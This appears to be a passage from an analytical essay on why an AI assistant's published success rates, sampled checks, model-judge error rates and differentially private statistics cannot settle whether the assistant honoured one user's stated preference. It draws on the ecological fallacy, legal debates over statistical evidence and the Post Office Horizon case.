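Companies can publish such counts without identifying anyone. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Together, these figures imply that roughly one in seven of those users' messages showed such signs, if they wrote about as many messages as everyone else. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study of how assistants may undermine people's judgement, gives its rates per conversation. It estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 involving a severely vulnerable user. Those conversations could come from 300,000 people, or from 30,000 people with ten conversations each.

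Tests that run the same task for several users give some idea of how failures are distributed in practice. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, tested six agents that operate phone apps by looking at the screen. They gave the agents versions of the same 120 tasks for ten invented users, whose apps contained different posts, songs and messages. The agents succeeded 50% of the time on average. The average for individual users ranged from 43.8% to 53.1%, so no user fared dramatically worse than the others. But depending on the agent, only 17% to 26% of tasks succeeded for all ten users. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, that figure would be about 0.1%, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks more than in certain users.

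Park and colleagues also found that an agent's average success can rise while its consistency across users falls. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised one agent's average success from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of tasks it completed for every user fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. A company that published only the average would have reported an improvement. A second round of training, which compared results across users, raised both figures.

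*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) studies systems that score several possible answers for a user and choose the highest-scoring one. The scores worked reasonably well for most users, but for some they had almost no relation to the quality of the answers. The paper reports the share of users for whom this happened, the kind of figure Ines would want to see beside an average.

### Patterns across people and within one person

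A company may also publish how its success rate varies with factors such as the length of a user's history or the subject of a request. These patterns may not hold for an individual user, although users may be tempted to apply them to themselves.

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) showed that a correlation between group averages can have the opposite sign to the correlation between individuals. In the 1930 US census, about 10% of foreign-born people aged ten and over were illiterate, compared with 3% of the native-born, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive, at +0.118. (A correlation runs from −1, when one thing always falls as the other rises, to +1, when they always rise together.) But across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of people who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate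 was −0.526. States with a higher share of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, which can happen if immigrants mostly settle where the native-born are unusually literate. Someone who had only the state figures might have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than natives.

The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from a relation between groups. Such conclusions are unreliable because group totals don't show who belongs to both groups. Say a cluster contains 1,000 users, of whom 300 have made a request about food and 50 have had some request broken. Anywhere from 0 to 50 people could be in both categories. The failure rate among people who, like Ines, have made a request about food could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 17%.

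The strength of the relation also depends on how large the groups are. When Robinson grouped the same people into nine large regions instead of 48 states, the correlation went from −0.526 to −0.619. An analyst who clusters conversations chooses the number of clusters, and that choice alone could make a relation between clusters stronger or weaker.

Data on individuals would avoid Robinson's problem, but a relation across people can still differ from the relation within one person over time. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, borrow an example from typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more experienced, yet any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

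Something similar could happen with assistants. Users with long histories might have the highest success rates because people whose assistants ignore them give up and leave. For each user who stays, the assistant might still get worse as the history grows, as models did in Guo and colleagues' tests. Comparing users would then suggest that a long history helps, even though Ines's was making her assistant worse.

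Fisher and colleagues looked for such differences in six earlier studies, most of which had asked people about their moods repeatedly over days or weeks. For 14 of 15 measures, the average across people did not differ significantly from the average within them. Correlations between measures agreed less well. The correlation between fear and avoiding activities averaged 0.46 across people but 0.23 within one person over time, and it varied so much from person to person that a few people were less likely to avoid things when they were afraid. In all nine comparisons, correlations within individuals varied two to four times as much as correlations across people.

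That ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference. Each correlation across people came from a snapshot of largely the same participants, so those correlations were bound to be similar. But in the study of fear and avoidance, each person's own correlation was calculated from about 130 reports, and chance alone would produce a much smaller spread than the one observed, so the people did differ.

According to Fisher and colleagues, a group result applies to individuals only if the process is ergodic, meaning that it works the same way in everyone and is stable over time. Ines's case was not stable, since most of the breaches came early.

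### Guarantees on average and guarantees for each person

Statisticians have worked out fairly precisely what it takes to turn an average guarantee into one for each person. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range, such as 10 to 15 points, for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure.

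In one standard method, the statistician fits a prediction formula to half of the past patients and measures how far its predictions miss for the other half. The statistician then makes the range just wide enough to have covered about 95% of those misses. If new patients come from the same population, at least 95% of their outcomes will fall inside their ranges, whatever the data look like. In symbols, P{Y ∈ C(X)} ≥ 0.95, where X is what the doctor knows about the patient, Y is the outcome and C(X) is the range.

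But the 95% is an average over patients. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor could be wrong about every patient under 25 if the ranges for older patients were right more than 95% of the time. Each patient wants the conditional guarantee, P{Y ∈ C(X) | X = x} ≥ 0.95, meaning that the ranges are right at least 95% of the time for patients with their particular characteristics x. Earlier researchers had proved that no useful method can ensure this for all kinds of data. When the characteristics vary continuously, as age and weight do, the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average.

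Barber and colleagues therefore tried a compromise, a guarantee for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to keep the error rate below α in each such group is to keep it below α × δ overall. For 95% accuracy in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, the ranges must be right 99.5% of the time overall, which makes them much wider. The team proved that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still treats the impossibility results as settled and describes much work on weaker guarantees.

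The impossibility result doesn't apply to a company that checks past conversations, because the company is counting failures rather than predicting them, but the arithmetic behind the 99.5% still applies. If a group has a share δ of all occasions and the overall failure rate is f, the group's failure rate can be as high as f/δ, because that group might have had all the failures. At a published success rate of 95%, a group with half of the occasions could have a failure rate of 10%, and a group with a tenth of them could have 50%. A group with a twentieth could have 100%, which is what happened to the 500 users in the concentrated case.

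A single user has one ten-thousandth of the occasions. The overall failure rate can guarantee that the assistant honoured her preference at least 95% of the time only if it is no more than 5% of one ten-thousandth, or one failure in all 200,000 occasions.

### Which group Ines belongs to

The overall rate is weak evidence about Ines. Narrowing it to people like her is difficult because she resembles different people in different ways.

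*Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and found that models often recalled a preference without acting on it. Preferences about health and emotions were among the hardest. Ines's request is about health, which suggests a lower success rate than average. But she also stated it outright, which suggests a higher rate, because stated preferences were easier to follow in the tests by Guo and colleagues. Suppose a company found that its assistant honoured health requests on 80% of occasions and requests that users had stated outright on 97%. Ines belongs to both groups, and neither figure clearly applies to her.

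Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises when someone belongs to two groups with different rates and neither group lies inside the other (Roth and Tolbert, *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, 2025, adapting a definition from Hájek, *The reference class problem is your problem too*, 2007). The company could look only at people who belong to both, then only at those who also said "never", and then only at those who made the request in January. Each step makes the group more like Ines and leaves fewer people to count. At the end the group contains only Ines, and its rate is her own record of 34 in 40.

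Roth and Tolbert illustrate the problem with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, 10 paid. The crowd included 10 former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The chance that he paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on which group you put him in.

These particular numbers reveal that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one payer must have belonged to both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Totals for overlapping groups can occasionally settle an individual case in this way. Published statistics can expose someone in the same way, and Anthropic withholds any overlap between clusters that contains too few users.

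Roth and Tolbert's main result is more encouraging, at least for a company. One model might predict from the subject of a request and give Ines 80%, while another predicts from the wording and gives her 97%. The company can collect all the users for whom the second model's prediction is much higher than the first's, and measure how often the assistant honoured their preferences. The models' average predictions for this group are far apart, so at least one must be wrong, and the company can correct it. Each correction makes a model more accurate overall, so there can't be many. In one worked example, about 34,000 data points are enough to bring two reasonably good models within five percentage points of each other for 95% of people.

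So a company with enough data can avoid having two equally good models that disagree about many users. Ines could still be among the 5% for whom they disagree. Even if they agreed about her, their shared figure would describe how the assistant treats people with similar records. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for any individual.

### When a population result covers everyone

A population result settles every individual case if there were no failures at all. If a company checks every occasion of every user, makes no mistakes in checking, and finds no failures, then the assistant honoured Ines's preference throughout, because her occasions are among those checked. If there was exactly one failure in the 200,000 occasions, the assistant still honoured every user's preference at least 19 times out of 20.

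The check would have to compare what each user had asked for with that user's later conversations, which Anthropic Insights doesn't do. It would also have to be complete and free of errors, and real studies fall short of this in several ways.

Most aggregate analyses use samples. Suppose the company checks one occasion in a hundred, chosen at random, and finds no failures among the 2,000. At 95% confidence, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.15%, or 300 failures among the 200,000 occasions. Those could be one failure each for 300 users, or failures on all 20 occasions for 15 users. The sample would also probably include none of a given user's 20 occasions.

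Checking every occasion would not help if the company then left out small groups. Suppose it checked all 200,000 occasions perfectly, then clustered the failures and omitted any cluster with fewer than 50 users. If there were ten kinds of failure, each affecting 49 users on all twenty of their occasions, there would be 9,800 failures, almost as many as in the original example, but none of the clusters would appear. A reader who concluded that nothing had gone wrong would be mistaken about 490 people. If the company also published the total number of failures, the reader would at least know that they existed. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies, which is good for privacy but will hide larger groups.

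Harm to a small group is easy to miss even without a threshold. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that any effects are likely to occur in a small group of users and may not show up in platform-wide averages or samples.

The check will also make mistakes. With this many conversations, it would have to rely on a model judge, a language model that decides whether each one contains a failure. Suppose the judge looks at every occasion and never raises a false alarm, but misses 10% of failures at random. It would find 9,000 of the 10,000 failures, and the company would publish 95.5%, close to the true 95%. The effect on individual users depends on how the failures are distributed. If they are evenly spread, 1,000 users appear to have perfect records, and all of those records are wrong. If they are concentrated, the judge would clear someone by mistake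 only if it missed all twenty of their failures, which would practically never happen, so the 9,500 perfect records are all correct.

If a judge's misses were random, finding no failures anywhere would be strong evidence that there were very few. The judge would miss both of two failures only 1% of the time. But a judge that doesn't recognise "a lighter option" as a remark about someone's weight will probably miss it every time. The 1,000 missed failures might then make up the entire experience of 50 users.

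Real judges also raise false alarms, so they would hardly ever report zero failures even for a flawless assistant. If a judge wrongly flagged one good occasion in a thousand, it would flag about 200 of the 200,000. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives in its search for signs of crisis in order to detect a useful share of these rare cases. Somebody would have to review the flagged conversations before the company could say that none contained a failure.

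Population results are still useful to Ines. Suppose she learns that a new version of the assistant has a success rate of 99%, compared with 95% for the old one. If failures are random and she is a typical user, her chance of getting through 40 occasions without a failure rises from 13% to 67%. She therefore has good reason to prefer the new version and to be more confident that it will honour her preferences.

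It still doesn't establish how the assistant actually treated her, and whether a high enough probability could ever justify a verdict about her case is a separate question. Her own conversations barely affect the published figure. If the assistant had failed to honour her request on all 40 occasions instead of 6, the 34 extra failures would have lowered a rate based on 200,000 occasions by less than 0.02 percentage points.

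## Whether statistics alone can settle an individual case

Suppose the company finds that its assistant honoured stated preferences on 99.9% of all occasions. If failures were random, a user with 40 occasions would have about a 96% chance of never experiencing one. If the company told Ines that the assistant had honoured her request, the statement would be false, because six of the failures were hers. But the company doesn't know that when it writes to her, so whether it may tell her this depends on whether the rate gave it good enough grounds.

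Philosophers of law have argued since the 1970s about a similar problem, whether a court may find against someone only because most people in the same position are guilty.

### The gatecrasher and the Blue Bus

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the gatecrasher case in 1977. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a version in which a thousand people attend a stadium event but only ten bought tickets. John was in the crowd, and the court knows nothing else about him. The chance that he got in without paying is 99%, but most people feel it would be wrong to convict him. They would accept a video of him climbing the fence as evidence, even if such videos identified the wrong person one time in a hundred.

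Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* recounts the real lawsuit behind the Blue Bus case. In 1941 a driver in Winthrop, Massachusetts, swerved to avoid an oncoming bus and hit a parked car. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company, Rapid Transit, ran a line on that street. She sued the company and lost, and in 1945 the state's highest court upheld the decision, ruling that favourable "mathematical chances" were not enough. This is odd, because a civil court is supposed to ask only whether a claim is more likely true than false.

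In the version of the Blue Bus case that philosophers discuss, a bus causes a crash, nobody sees which bus it was, and the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Most people think a court shouldn't hold the company liable. They change their minds if an eyewitness says the bus was one of the company's, even if such witnesses are right only 70% of the time. The risk of a mistake is the same in both cases, so anyone who would treat them differently needs another reason.

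### Why good odds may not be enough

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggested that statistical evidence falls short because it lacks a causal link to the fact it is meant to prove. In her example, a weaving taxi forces a woman off the road at night, and six in ten of the taxis in town belong to Red Cab. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the taxi's colour would explain what the witness saw. If Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening, the party would explain why one of them was weaving. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis neither explains the accident nor results from it.

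Her argument for why this matters starts with the claim that people who say they know something give their word and invite the listener to rely on it. If the listener could lose by relying on it, good odds aren't enough. The speaker needs something that guarantees the claim, so that its truth isn't just luck. A jury does more than invite reliance, because it knows that others will act on its verdict. Market share doesn't supply a guarantee the way a causal link does, so there is something unjust about a verdict that rests on it alone, even when the verdict happens to be right.

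Ines's conversations barely affect the published rate, so the rate is hardly a result of how the assistant treated her. But Thomson accepts that statistics sometimes have the right kind of causal link to an individual case. If an employer's workforce differs greatly from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant. Similarly, a good memory system could explain both the 99.9% rate and the way the assistant treated Ines. Because the same assistant serves all users, the rate is better evidence about her than market share is about a bus, but it still doesn't show that the memory system worked for her. If the assistant never saved her January request, she is one of the exceptions the rate allows for.

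Enoch and colleagues have a different explanation, which starts from lotteries. Suppose you hold a ticket with a one in a million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place but you haven't heard the result. However confident you are, you don't know that you lost. Now suppose your ticket had better odds, but you have read in a newspaper that other numbers won. Even if the chance of a misprint means the probability that you won is again one in a million, you now know that you lost. If you had won, the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers and you would have believed it, whereas the odds of the lottery would have been the same whether you won or lost.

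A belief is sensitive if the person most probably wouldn't hold it if it were false. A finding based on market share fails this test, because the Blue Bus Company would own just as many buses if a competitor's bus had caused the crash. A belief based on the AI company's message to Ines fails too, because she would have received the same message even if the assistant had gone against her request all 40 times.

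Enoch and colleagues think sensitivity explains the intuition against convicting on statistics alone, but they don't think courts should pursue knowledge for its own sake. For their children, they would choose a legal system that convicts fewer innocent people over one that convicts only when it knows the accused is guilty. They distrust statistics because of their effect on incentives, an argument they adapt from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. If a court convicts John because 98% of the crowd didn't pay, it will convict him whether or not he buys a ticket, so he has no legal incentive to buy one.

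The incentives are a little different for an AI company, because it can improve its own success rate, whereas John can't control the crowd. If the company could answer every user with that rate, it would have a good reason to improve it but very little reason to repair a fault that affected only Ines, since the repair wouldn't change the answer.

Smith argues that sensitivity is the wrong test of whether a court may rely on evidence. A lying witness's testimony isn't sensitive, but a court with no reason to doubt the witness may still rely on it. Statistical evidence can be sensitive. In his example, Joe is one of 100 people who carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of them has paid. If Joe stole on impulse and would otherwise have gone home with nothing, the evidence against him is sensitive, because it would have been different had he been innocent, but it would still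 be wrong to convict him on it. A court couldn't apply the test anyway, because it would first have to know whether Joe was guilty.

The published rate has the same problem. It would have fallen sharply if the assistant had ignored Ines because its memory had stopped working for everyone, but it would barely have changed if the fault had affected only her account. Nobody can tell from the rate which of these would have happened.

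Smith proposes testing whether evidence gives a claim normic support, meaning that, given the evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If a witness says that the Blue Bus Company owned the bus and the testimony is false, there must be an explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo. If the only evidence is that the company owns most of the buses, and this one belonged to another company, there is nothing to explain, because other companies own the rest.

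On this view, too, the rate is not enough to justify telling Ines that the assistant honoured her request. Even at 99.9% there are some failures, and a few of them could be hers without anything unusual having happened. But if someone had read all 40 conversations and reported no mention of calories or her weight, a breach would need an explanation. The reader might have been careless, a conversation might have been missing, or the reader might not have counted "a lighter option" as a mention.

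Police sometimes identify a suspect only by running DNA from a crime scene through a database. Smith's standard would rule out a conviction based on the match alone, because a coincidental match, however unlikely, wouldn't need a special explanation. Some courts have convicted people on little more than such a match, and Smith accepts that one could treat this conflict as a reason to reject his standard instead of the convictions.

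### The case for trusting the odds

Legal probabilism is the view that a standard of proof, such as "beyond reasonable doubt", is a level of probability. Hedden and Colyvan's *Legal Probabilism* (2019) defends it against various objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* treats cases like the gatecrasher as a key challenge to the view. Ross, a philosopher who has surveyed the debate, says it is "heretical" in recent philosophy to defend holding the Blue Bus Company liable. The arguments for holding it liable are better than that word suggests.

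One argument for relying on statistics is that ignoring good evidence leads to more mistakes. In 100 crashes like the one in the Blue Bus case, a court that always clears the company will be wrong about 70 times, compared with about 30 for a court that always finds against it. Always finding against the company is unfair in a different way, because it would pay for all 100 crashes and its competitors, who would pay for none, would have little reason to drive carefully. Similarly, if a person who read Ines's conversations would reach the wrong conclusion 5% of the time and a guess based on the rate would be wrong 4% of the time, it is hard to say why she should prefer the reader.

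People also rely on statistics for much of what they think they know. Smith discusses John Hawthorne's example of someone who believes they won't be able to afford an African safari next year. If they're right, they aren't about to win a large lottery prize. But if the odds can't justify believing they won't win, it is unclear what justifies the belief about the safari. Smith thinks his account can deal with this, but it's a serious problem for anyone who says that odds never justify a belief.

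Hunt and Mostyn (2019), a mathematician and an English judge, argue that following the laws of probability keeps a court's findings consistent and avoids potentially unjust contradictions. They don't claim that probabilistic reasoning is enough for good fact-finding, or even that courts always need it. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that concerns about knowledge don't straightforwardly show that statistics are insufficient to establish legal responsibility.

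Eyewitness testimony also may not be so different from statistical evidence. Ross points out that we can use the record of similar witnesses to estimate the chance that a witness is mistaken, and that the literature has no clear definition of statistical evidence. Thomson replies that all evidence may well be statistical in the end. A court can use statistics about how often witnesses mistake colours to judge how confident it can be that the taxi's colour caused the testimony, but the statistics don't replace that causal link.

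This matters for model judges, which have published error rates. Smith describes a case where a court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, when 90% of such trucks belonged to Hertz. He argues that the logo was evidence about that particular truck, and that attaching a percentage to it made no difference. By the same reasoning, a model judge that has read Ines's March conversation gives evidence about that conversation, because it would probably have reached a different verdict if the curry recipe had come without a calorie count. But a model may give different verdicts when the company runs it twice on the same conversation. A mistake could then depend on which run the company used, which is more like losing a lottery than being misled by a witness. Model judges therefore seem to differ in kind from published rates, though less clearly than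 human witnesses do.

### When the user has already complained

A success rate is least informative when a user complains, which is perhaps when a company is most tempted to quote it. The British Post Office made this mistake with Horizon, a computer system that kept its branches' accounts. It held subpostmasters, who ran the branches, responsible for shortfalls that Horizon reported. When they complained, it often replied that the system was "robust", according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020).

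When nearly 600 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, its expert reasoned that one known bug had occurred 16 times in about 3 million monthly branch accounts, so the chance of its affecting a given branch in a given month was about 16 in 3 million. He calculated that it would take 50,000 similar bugs to give a one in ten chance that one of them had affected a particular claimant in a particular month. Dawson, in *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*, compares this to arguing that a murder defendant is almost certainly innocent because murder is rare. The calculation might work for a random subpostmaster, but the claimants were people who said that bugs had affected them.

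In a 2019 judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), the High Court rejected the expert's approach and refused to treat the "law of averages" as an answer to individual complaints. One bug had gone undiscovered for five years and affected subpostmasters with an outreach branch. Few branches were of this kind, so the bug looked insignificant across the network even though it mattered to the people it affected.

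A complaint raises the probability that the assistant failed to honour a particular user's preferences. Suppose a company has 10,000 users and the assistant failed 200 of them once each, giving a success rate of 99.9% over 200,000 occasions. A tenth of those 200 users complain, and so does one in a thousand of the others, by mistake. The company receives about 30 complaints, of which 20 are justified. Only 2% of all users experienced a failure, but about two-thirds of those who complained did. The real proportion would depend on how often people complain without cause, which the success rate doesn't show.

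A complaint also gives the company something specific to check. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) objects that in the gatecrasher case we start with a person and look for an offence, whereas real trials start with a particular act. Ines could point to the calorie count under the curry recipe, and someone at the company could read that conversation.

### A filter that covers everyone

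Some general facts settle individual cases. Suppose Ines has told an AI company not to train its models on her chats, and the company has a filter that removes every opted-out chat from the training data. If all her chats carried the opt-out mark when the filter ran, and chats can't reach the training data by any other route, then the company didn't train on hers. This conclusion doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely the filter was to work for her.

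Thomson describes a similar case, in which Bertha buys a lottery ticket and the seller tears up the stub. The organisers will draw the winner from the stubs, so she can't win. Someone who knows about the stub can plausibly claim to know that she will lose, which they couldn't do from the odds alone. The filter also passes Smith's test, because if one of Ines's chats had got through, there would have to be an explanation, such as a bug or a missing mark.

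A lot depends on how the company verified the filter, though. If it tested the filter on 10,000 opted-out chats and none got through, up to about 0.03% might still do so in general, so the test would give only a rate. To settle one user's case, the company needs to know how the filter works and which routes the data can take. Proving this to outsiders is a separate technical problem. The company also needs to know that Ines's chats carried the opt-out mark.

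In the Horizon case, the Post Office asserted such a mechanism without checking it properly. In 2015 its staff drafted an assurance that neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu, which supported Horizon, could edit a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. If true, this would have covered every branch, but the court found that it was false.

No simple filter could show whether the assistant honoured Ines's request about calories and her weight. A program could block every answer containing the word "calorie", and the company could truthfully tell her that the word had never appeared. But the program would allow the phrase "a lighter option" and block an answer about the calories in her father's hospital meals.

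### What the company may tell her

Courts are an imperfect model for this problem. Much of the reluctance to convict on statistics comes from the harm a guilty verdict does to the defendant, and nobody goes to prison if the company wrongly tells Ines that the assistant honoured her request. The company would be clearing itself, and courts clear defendants without proof of innocence. But an acquittal doesn't establish innocence, and Scottish law long had a separate verdict of "not proven". If Ines hasn't complained, the company can say it has no sign of a failure in her case, which is different from saying there wasn't one.

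A court also must reach a verdict on the evidence it has, while the company can claim less or look for more evidence. Thomson imagines you telling someone that there is cold chicken in the fridge, on the grounds that you put it there this morning. That is normally fine, but if the other person would suffer a terrible loss if you were wrong, you ought to get up and look. The company has Ines's conversations, or at least had them when it calculated the rate.

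How much evidence the company needs depends on what it wants to do with the claim. If it is choosing which model to release, the success rate is the right evidence, because the choice affects all its users. Enoch and colleagues likewise suggest that using statistics to allocate resources or take precautions may not be suspect at all.

To reassure Ines, the company can tell her the rate and say that the assistant very probably honoured her request, provided it has no reason to think her case is unusual. It shouldn't say that the assistant did honour it. The difference would hardly matter if she had only asked for no asterisks. But if she is recovering from an eating disorder and decides to plan her meals with the assistant because of the message, a false assurance could harm her.

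A company needs more evidence to refuse redress than to grant it. To reject Ines's complaint, the company should examine the conversations she complained about. But if it discovers that the memory system lost every request saved on one day in January, it can offer a refund to everyone who saved a request that day, without showing that the assistant later ignored each one. Some of these users would get a refund for a failure they never experienced, but the company can easily afford that.

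## Why anonymised results say so little about one person's case

A company can look at Ines's conversations before it answers her, but readers of its published results can't. They also can't work out from those results how the assistant treated her, because the company anonymised them to prevent this. The more effective the anonymisation, the less readers can learn about her from the results.

### Three tests of anonymity

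The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out three tests for whether data is anonymous under EU law. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz (2026), the Board took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the wording may change. Anthropic already applies the three tests to the results it shares with outside researchers.

The first test, no record isolation, requires that no combination of details in the data belongs to only one person. A record means everything in the data known to concern the same person, so a long record is more likely to be unique than a short one. Of the thousands of people who asked for a vegetable curry in March, very few had also asked in January not to hear about their weight, and then asked about the calories in their father's hospital meals. A study that linked Ines's conversations to compare her request with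 the later answers would therefore make her easier to isolate. Anthropic says that attackers gain little by combining its studies because each one draws its own random sample, but that it would revisit this if it ever supported research that follows users over time.

The second test, no linkage, requires that nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere. If Ines had complained on a public forum about the calorie count under her curry recipe, a reader might match her post to a record with the same recipe and date.

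The third test, no inference, matters most here. The data must not support any "specific and meaningful" conclusion about an individual. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights or interests, and if it depends on the data in question and couldn't have come from general knowledge or facts about the population. In the Board's example, someone who reads that green is a popular colour could infer that Connor likes green. That conclusion is specific but not meaningful, because it comes from a fact about people in general.

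Now suppose a published result let readers conclude that the assistant had honoured Ines's request throughout. That conclusion would be about one identifiable person. It could affect her interests, since the company could use it to dismiss a complaint, and it would reveal that she had asked the assistant not to mention her weight. It would also have to depend on her own conversations, because otherwise it would just be a guess from the general rate. The result would fail the third test for the same reason that it would be useful to her. (Failing a test doesn't automatically make data personal under the draft, but it does require further analysis.)

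One way to check whether a conclusion depends on someone's data is to produce the result with and without that person's records. If the conclusion follows only when the records are included, it depends on them. A success rate of 95% over 200,000 occasions does not depend on Ines's records, because it would be practically the same without them. Anonymisation is meant to achieve this independence from any one person's records, which some philosophers object to in statistical evidence.

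Counts can still expose people when everyone in a group is alike. In another of the EDPB's examples, employees rate their company's culture from 1 to 5, and each line manager learns only how many team members chose each score. If the whole team took part and nobody chose more than 3, the manager knows that every member is critical. A company that published a perfect success rate across all users would likewise disclose something about each user.

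### A limit on what anyone can detect

Differential privacy turns the comparison with and without a person's data into a mathematical condition. The method that produces the published result has to include some randomness, so that the same logs can lead to different results. Let D and D′ be two sets of logs that differ in one record. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

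P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The number ε limits how far apart the two probabilities can be, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the record makes no difference to what the company is likely to publish.

Researchers define "differ in one record" in two ways. One set of logs may contain a record that the other lacks, or both may contain it with different contents, as in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022). The second definition fits Ines better, because her March conversation took place either way and the question is what the assistant wrote in it. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so a method that guarantees ε under the first definition guarantees only 2ε under the second.

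Say that in D the assistant printed a calorie count under her curry recipe, that in D′ it didn't, and that everything else is the same. Somebody who sees only the published result wants to know which of these happened. However they decide, some results will lead them to say "breach" and others won't. Call the first group S. Their false-alarm rate is the chance of a result in S when there was no breach, P(M(D′) ∈ S). Their detection rate is the chance of a result in S when there was one, P(M(D) ∈ S). Substituting these into the definition gives

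detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ.

*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives the limit in this form. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows the converse, that any method that keeps to such limits on false alarms and missed detections is differentially private.

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test can detect at most 2.718 × 5%, or 13.6%, of breaches, which is about one in seven. This limit holds even for someone who has unlimited computing power and has read every other conversation in the logs.

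Ines's assistant broke her request in six conversations, which should make the breaches easier to detect. Suppose ε is 0.1 for each conversation. If we change the logs from no breaches to six, one conversation at a time, each change multiplies the probability of a result in S by at most e^0.1. Six changes multiply it by at most e^0.6, or about 1.82, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate has a detection rate of at most 9.1%. Reporting a breach at random 5% of the time, without looking at the result, would have a detection rate of 5%.

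Because of this limit, the company couldn't use a published result to reassure Ines, and she couldn't use one to prove her complaint. If a reader knew everything else in the logs and thought it equally likely that all six conversations had gone well or that all six had gone badly, no published result could put the chance that they had gone well outside the range of about 35% to 65%.

### Why population facts survive

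The same method can reveal a lot about users in general. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near, Darais and colleagues treat revealing useful information about the population as part of what makes an analysis privacy-preserving.

For the company with 10,000 failures on 200,000 occasions, changing one conversation changes the number of failures by at most one. The company can therefore achieve ε = 0.1 by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution to that number, with an average size of 1/ε, or 10. About 95% of the time, the noise will be less than 30 in either direction, so the published success rate will be within 0.015 percentage points of the true rate of 95%, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose.

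The noise makes Ines's six failures hard to detect. A reader who knows about the other 9,994 failures could report a breach whenever the published count exceeds that number by 23 or more. The reader would then raise a false alarm 5% of the time and detect her six failures 9.1% of the time, which is the most the limit allows.

The noise also prevents a company from publishing the only population result that would have settled her case, a complete and accurate check that found no failures. Under differential privacy, a company can't publish an exact zero, because a single failure would have made that result impossible. It would have to publish a noisy count such as 4 or −7, and a reader couldn't rule out six failures, all of them hers.

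### What counts as a record, and how large ε can be

The guarantee depends on whether a record is one conversation or everything from one user. If ε is 0.1 per conversation, the guarantee for all 40 of Ines's relevant conversations together is ε = 4. With 5% false alarms, the formula limits the detection rate to 273%, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 100%. If ε is 0.1 per user, her whole history counts as one record and the detection rate is at most 5.5%, however many breaches there were.

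If no user has more than 40 occasions, protecting all of a user's occasions together takes 40 times as much noise as protecting each one separately. The published success rate will still usually be within 0.6 percentage points of the truth, which a company could reasonably accept. But the extra noise would make the rate even less informative about Ines.

The limit on detection weakens quickly as ε grows, because ε is in the exponent. With a 5% false alarm rate, the limit is 37% at ε = 2 and passes 100% just before ε = 3. A second limit, which comes from applying the definition to the results that don't raise an alarm, still holds there, but it only keeps detection below about 95%.

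Real systems often use values in this range or above it, as a list kept by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines shows. Apple used ε = 2 to learn which types of health data people record most, and ε = 16 to learn on which websites people mute autoplaying videos. Desfontaines converted these figures to cover one user's data for one day, so the guarantee for a month could be up to thirty times weaker.

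The guarantee limits what the published results could reveal in the worst case. *Setting $\varepsilon$ is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how researchers compare this limit with the success of known attacks, which can be much lower. Even when a large ε makes the limit weak, a breach may still be undetectable, so Ines can't assume that the published results will tell her anything.

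### What Urania gives up

Counts are easy to protect by adding noise, but descriptions of conversations are not. Tamkin and colleagues wrote in the original Clio paper that Clio's rich textual descriptions made formal privacy guarantees difficult to apply. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system with such a guarantee.

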